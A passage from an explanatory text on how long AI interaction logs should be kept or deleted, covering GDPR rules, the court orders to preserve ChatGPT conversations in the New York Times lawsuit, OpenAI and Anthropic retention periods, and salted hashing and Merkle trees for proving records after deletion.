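The flexible answer is better, mainly because the strict one can harm the wrong side. The family can't renew proof that the manufacturer holds. If an expired signature made a log worthless, a manufacturer with a damaging log could let the proof lapse and then object to its own record. A court should drop any legal presumption that came with the signature, look at the remaining evidence, and hold the lapse against the party that could have prevented it. If the manufacturer offers an unrenewed log in its own favour, it should have to support the log with other evidence, such as the hospital's copy or a dated report from an outsider who checked the signature before 2040.

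## When personal data in AI records must be deleted

A transcript that could settle a lawsuit in 2038 can also harm the people it describes for as long as it exists. The newborn's log contains the baby's medical details, probably some of the mother's, and the name of the doctor who accepted the dose. Chatbot conversations can be even more intimate. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that ChatGPT conversations include letters to partners, questions about immigration status, personal finances and investigative journalism.

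The risk grows with every year of storage. If a hospital's archive has a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, a log kept for six months has about a 0.5% chance of leaking, and one kept for 25 years has about a 22% chance. The people with access also change, so a question about immigration status that was harmless when asked may become dangerous under a later government. Even without a leak, people may read conversations that users thought were private. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies read such conversations without users' consent.

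### When EU law requires deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep data about identifiable people only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. This principle, called storage limitation, applies even if nobody asks for deletion. The GDPR allows longer storage for research and public archives, with safeguards, and this exception could cover some re-examination of old transcripts for misalignment.

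People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. According to the law firm CMS, one ground is that the original purpose has ended, for instance because both sides have fulfilled a contract. But there are exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The UK has kept both exceptions in its own version of the GDPR.

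Suppose the newborn's parents ask the hospital in June 2031 to erase the log. The hospital can refuse until 1 September, because the AI Act requires it to keep the log for at least six months, but after that it needs another reason to refuse.

The parents may instead want the hospital to keep the log. If the hospital no longer needs it but the family needs it for a claim, the GDPR lets them ask the hospital to restrict the data rather than delete it. The hospital must then store the log and can do little else with it. This right can help a family that suspects a mistake, but only if they know the log exists.

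### Whether a possible lawsuit justifies keeping data

The exception for legal claims clearly covers a dispute that has already begun, but it is less clear whether it covers claims that nobody has made yet. The word "establish" suggests that an organisation may keep evidence before anyone sues. However, almost any record could matter in some future lawsuit, so if the mere possibility of a claim justified keeping data, storage limitation would have little effect.

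A sensible reading is that the organisation must be able to name the kind of claim it expects, explain why these particular data would matter, and say when the claim would expire. The hospital could probably justify keeping the newborn's weight, the dose, the software version and the doctor's approval until September 2038, when the ordinary product claim expires. Keeping every baby's log until 2053 would be harder to justify, because the longer limit covers only injuries that are slow to emerge. The hospital would have a better case for keeping only the logs that involve drugs known to cause such injuries. The same argument would not justify keeping thirty years of conversations with a chatbot that gives visitors parking directions.

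The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar approach. Its guidance *How long can we keep logs for?*, updated in November 2025, sets no fixed period. Organisations should keep logs only as long as necessary, but allow for internal investigations or criminal proceedings that may need them for longer. They should also consider how much they hold and whether they can store it safely and search it. The guidance covers only law enforcement bodies, such as the police, so it doesn't bind a hospital. But being able to search matters for any log, since an organisation can hardly defend keeping sensitive data as evidence if it can't find anything in it.

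### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept deleting conversations, many at users' request.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order, so Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

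The order covered most ChatGPT accounts and companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention.

The next day, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the judge that the order required it to disregard its legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that she replied at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it permissible to infer that some users would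 delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

This is a weak reason to distrust any particular user, but it points to a statistical problem. Suppose 100 of a million chats reproduce articles, and users delete 60% of those but only 10% of the others. The share of the remaining chats that reproduce articles would be less than half the original share.

The duty to save new data ended by agreement on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore had less protection than a German who did the same. OpenAI also had to continue saving the logs of accounts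 linked to almost ninety listed websites, wherever the users were.

### Later orders to hand over chats

A separate dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers' estimate implied that only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million were likely to be relevant to their requests.

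Stein upheld this order too, in January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even unrelated chats could help OpenAI argue that its use of the articles was fair. The court considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the data.

In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, again with identifying details removed, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these chats predate the filter OpenAI introduced to stop its models repeating protected text.

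In their July motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and continued deleting after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace over a million chats in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals. They also allege that OpenAI wrongly denied being able to search its logs, after it told the court that it would first have to decompress every conversation. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the motion (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a decision on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

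Removing personal details can also ruin the evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to redact the 20 million chats, and it made over 19 billion redactions, roughly 950 per chat. According to the News Plaintiffs, the magistrate judge called the result "unusable". An organisation that expects to share its logs should test its redaction tool on a few hundred of them and check that a stranger can still follow what happened.

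### How long OpenAI and Anthropic keep conversations

The hospital or the manufacturer shouldn't count on the model's host to keep a second copy. The periods below come from OpenAI's statement on the lawsuit, OpenAI's current API documentation, and two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Service | Normal period | Main exceptions |
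|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI uses to detect abuse | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. Some features store data until the customer deletes them. |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training. If flagged as breaking the rules, 2 years for the text and 7 for the safety scores. |
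| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | The same periods for flagged text and scores. Some features store data for longer. |

In the newborn case, a host with the usual 30-day period would delete its copy of the dose calculation by 31 March 2031. A wrong dose for a baby probably wouldn't trigger an abuse filter, so the longer periods wouldn't apply. If a filter did flag the session, the host might still have a safety score in 2037 but not the text behind it, so nobody could check whether the score was right.

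### How zero data retention works

Under zero data retention, the host processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. At OpenAI, customers need approval for this arrangement. It keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and overrides any request to store an answer. But OpenAI lists several exceptions:

- Some features, including stored conversations, uploaded files and hosted agents, can keep data anyway.
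- OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse, so that a person can review them.
- OpenAI can withdraw a model from the arrangement for a particular customer, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and let staff read it.
- In another variant, it keeps encrypted content that staff can't review unless the law requires it.
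- Outside tools that the model calls follow their own retention rules.

Some serious risks only become visible across several sessions, so they are hard to detect if nothing is stored. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system that looks for such risks automatically. The content stays on the customer's servers or, in a version still in development, on OpenAI's servers under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert.

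Zero retention protects confidentiality well, but it leaves the customer as the only holder of the evidence. If the manufacturer has a zero-retention arrangement and edits its log in 2037, the family will have no host's copy to compare it with. This is one reason the Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's choice of zero retention was reasonable.

The host could help verify the log without keeping any text. Before discarding each prompt and answer, it could sign a hash of them and send the signature to the customer and an outside custodian. If someone later edited an entry in the log, it would not match its signature. The host's billing data might also reveal calls that the manufacturer never logged.

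### Guessing a short answer from its hash

A hash of deleted text can reveal the text if it had only a few possible values. Suppose a log contains the answer to "Is the mother HIV-positive?" and the hospital later deletes the answer but keeps its hash. A toy hash adds up the numbers that computers use for the letters and keeps the last two digits. For "yes", the sum is 121 + 101 + 115 = 337, so the hash is 37. For "no", the sum is 110 + 111 = 221, so the hash is 21. Anyone who finds the hash 37 can try both words and learn the answer.

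SHA-256 has the same weakness, because an attacker can hash each likely value and look for a match without reversing the hash. There are only 1,000 doses between 0.1 and 100 mg in steps of 0.1 mg, and about 40,000 possible birth dates for a living person. An ordinary computer can try them all in under a second.

To prevent this, the hospital adds a random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing. With a salt of 58, "yes" becomes 337 + 58 = 395, so the hash is 95. An attacker who sees 95 but doesn't know the salt can't tell whether the text was "yes" or "no", because "no" with a salt of 74 also gives 95. Real salts are usually at least 16 random bytes long, so there are far too many possibilities to try. Every record needs its own salt.

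The salt has to stay secret. If the hospital deletes the answer but leaves the salt next to the hash, an attacker can guess the answer as easily as before. But if everyone destroys the salt, nobody can use the hash to confirm a copy of the text. The best arrangement is for the hospital to give the family a copy of the log with its salts, and later delete both from its own systems. If the family produces the log in 2038, an expert can hash it with the salts and compare the results with the hashes the hospital kept.

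### Deleting the text and keeping the proof

A hospital can delete the text of one record in a Merkle tree and still prove the others, as long as it keeps the deleted record's hash. The four records in the newborn's log have the hashes 41, 07, 88 and 23, and the root is 77. If the hospital deletes the text of record 1 but keeps 41, it can still prove record 2 by combining 07 with 41, then combining the result with 87. If it also removed 41 and rebuilt the tree from the other three records, the new root would not match the 2031 timestamp.

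To delete records 1 and 2 together, the hospital can discard both of their hashes and keep only the combined hash, 30. The remaining records still produce 77, because 3 × 30 + 87 = 177. A hospital that puts each patient on a separate branch could delete all of a patient's records and keep one number. If it also gave each field its own salted hash, it could delete the mother's medical history while keeping the baby's weight.

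Backups make deletion harder because a copy of the log may survive on tapes that are hard to edit. The hospital can prepare by encrypting each patient's records with a separate key. To delete a patient's records, it destroys every copy of that patient's key, which makes the encrypted files unreadable wherever they are. This is slightly weaker than erasing the data, because someone may have copied the key earlier, or an eavesdropper may have recorded the RSA-encrypted key in transit and could read it once RSA is broken.

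Restricting access is a compromise for data the hospital still has good reason to keep. It could move old logs to separate storage, require two people to approve each search and record who looked at what. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the chats it saved under the 2025 order. These limits reduce casual misuse, but they can't stop a court from ordering the hospital to hand over the logs.

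| What the hospital does | What someone can still prove | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the text, keeps its salted hash, and the family has the text and salt | The family's copy is unchanged since the timestamp | The hospital's own copy |
| Deletes the text and every copy of the salt | An entry existed at that time | Any way to confirm what it contained |
| Destroys the encryption key | The encrypted file is unchanged | The contents, unless someone has another copy |
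| Deletes one record's text from a Merkle tree | The other records are unchanged | The deleted text |
| Restricts access | Everything it could before | Nothing, but the privacy risk remains |

A hash can't restore deleted text, so if the only copy is gone, the family can't use the hash to prove that the software recommended 6 mg.

The hospital can combine these methods by setting different periods for content and proof. It might keep the full transcript for thirty months, and the weight, dose, version and approval until the product claim expires. It might keep the hashes and a note of the deletion for longer. Nobody can rehash deleted text, so before deleting any, the hospital should hash it with a second algorithm and timestamp the result, in case SHA-256 fails.

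A retained hash may itself count as personal data. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data are not always personal data for someone who has no realistic way to identify the people involved. A timestamp authority that holds only a salted hash probably has no realistic way to identify the patient, but the hospital does as long as it has the salt or stores the hash under the patient's name.

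### The case for deletion and the case for keeping records

The strongest argument for deletion is that an organisation can't leak, sell or hand over data it doesn't have. A court order can override its promises about stored data, as happened in 2025 to ChatGPT users who had no part in the copyright dispute behind the order. Removing names gives limited protection because people describe their jobs, towns and illnesses in free text, and a few such details can identify someone. People who expect permanent records may also stop asking for help with the problems that worry them most.

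Supporters of longer retention can answer that deletion favours whoever controls the log. A manufacturer can cite its customers' privacy while removing the evidence of its own mistake, and the victims may never learn what evidence they lost. Deletion also can't be undone, whereas an organisation that keeps a record can still delete it later, though privacy advocates can fairly reply that a leak can't be undone either.

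The conflict is sharpest when the people in the records are not involved in the dispute, as in the ChatGPT case. In such cases, courts should prefer small samples and delete them when the case ends. In the newborn case, the child has the strongest interest both in keeping the log private and in preserving it. The hospital could give the parents a copy with the salts when the baby goes home, and tell them when it plans to delete its own copy. Many families would lose theirs within a few years, so the hospital would still need to keep the few fields that a claim depends on.
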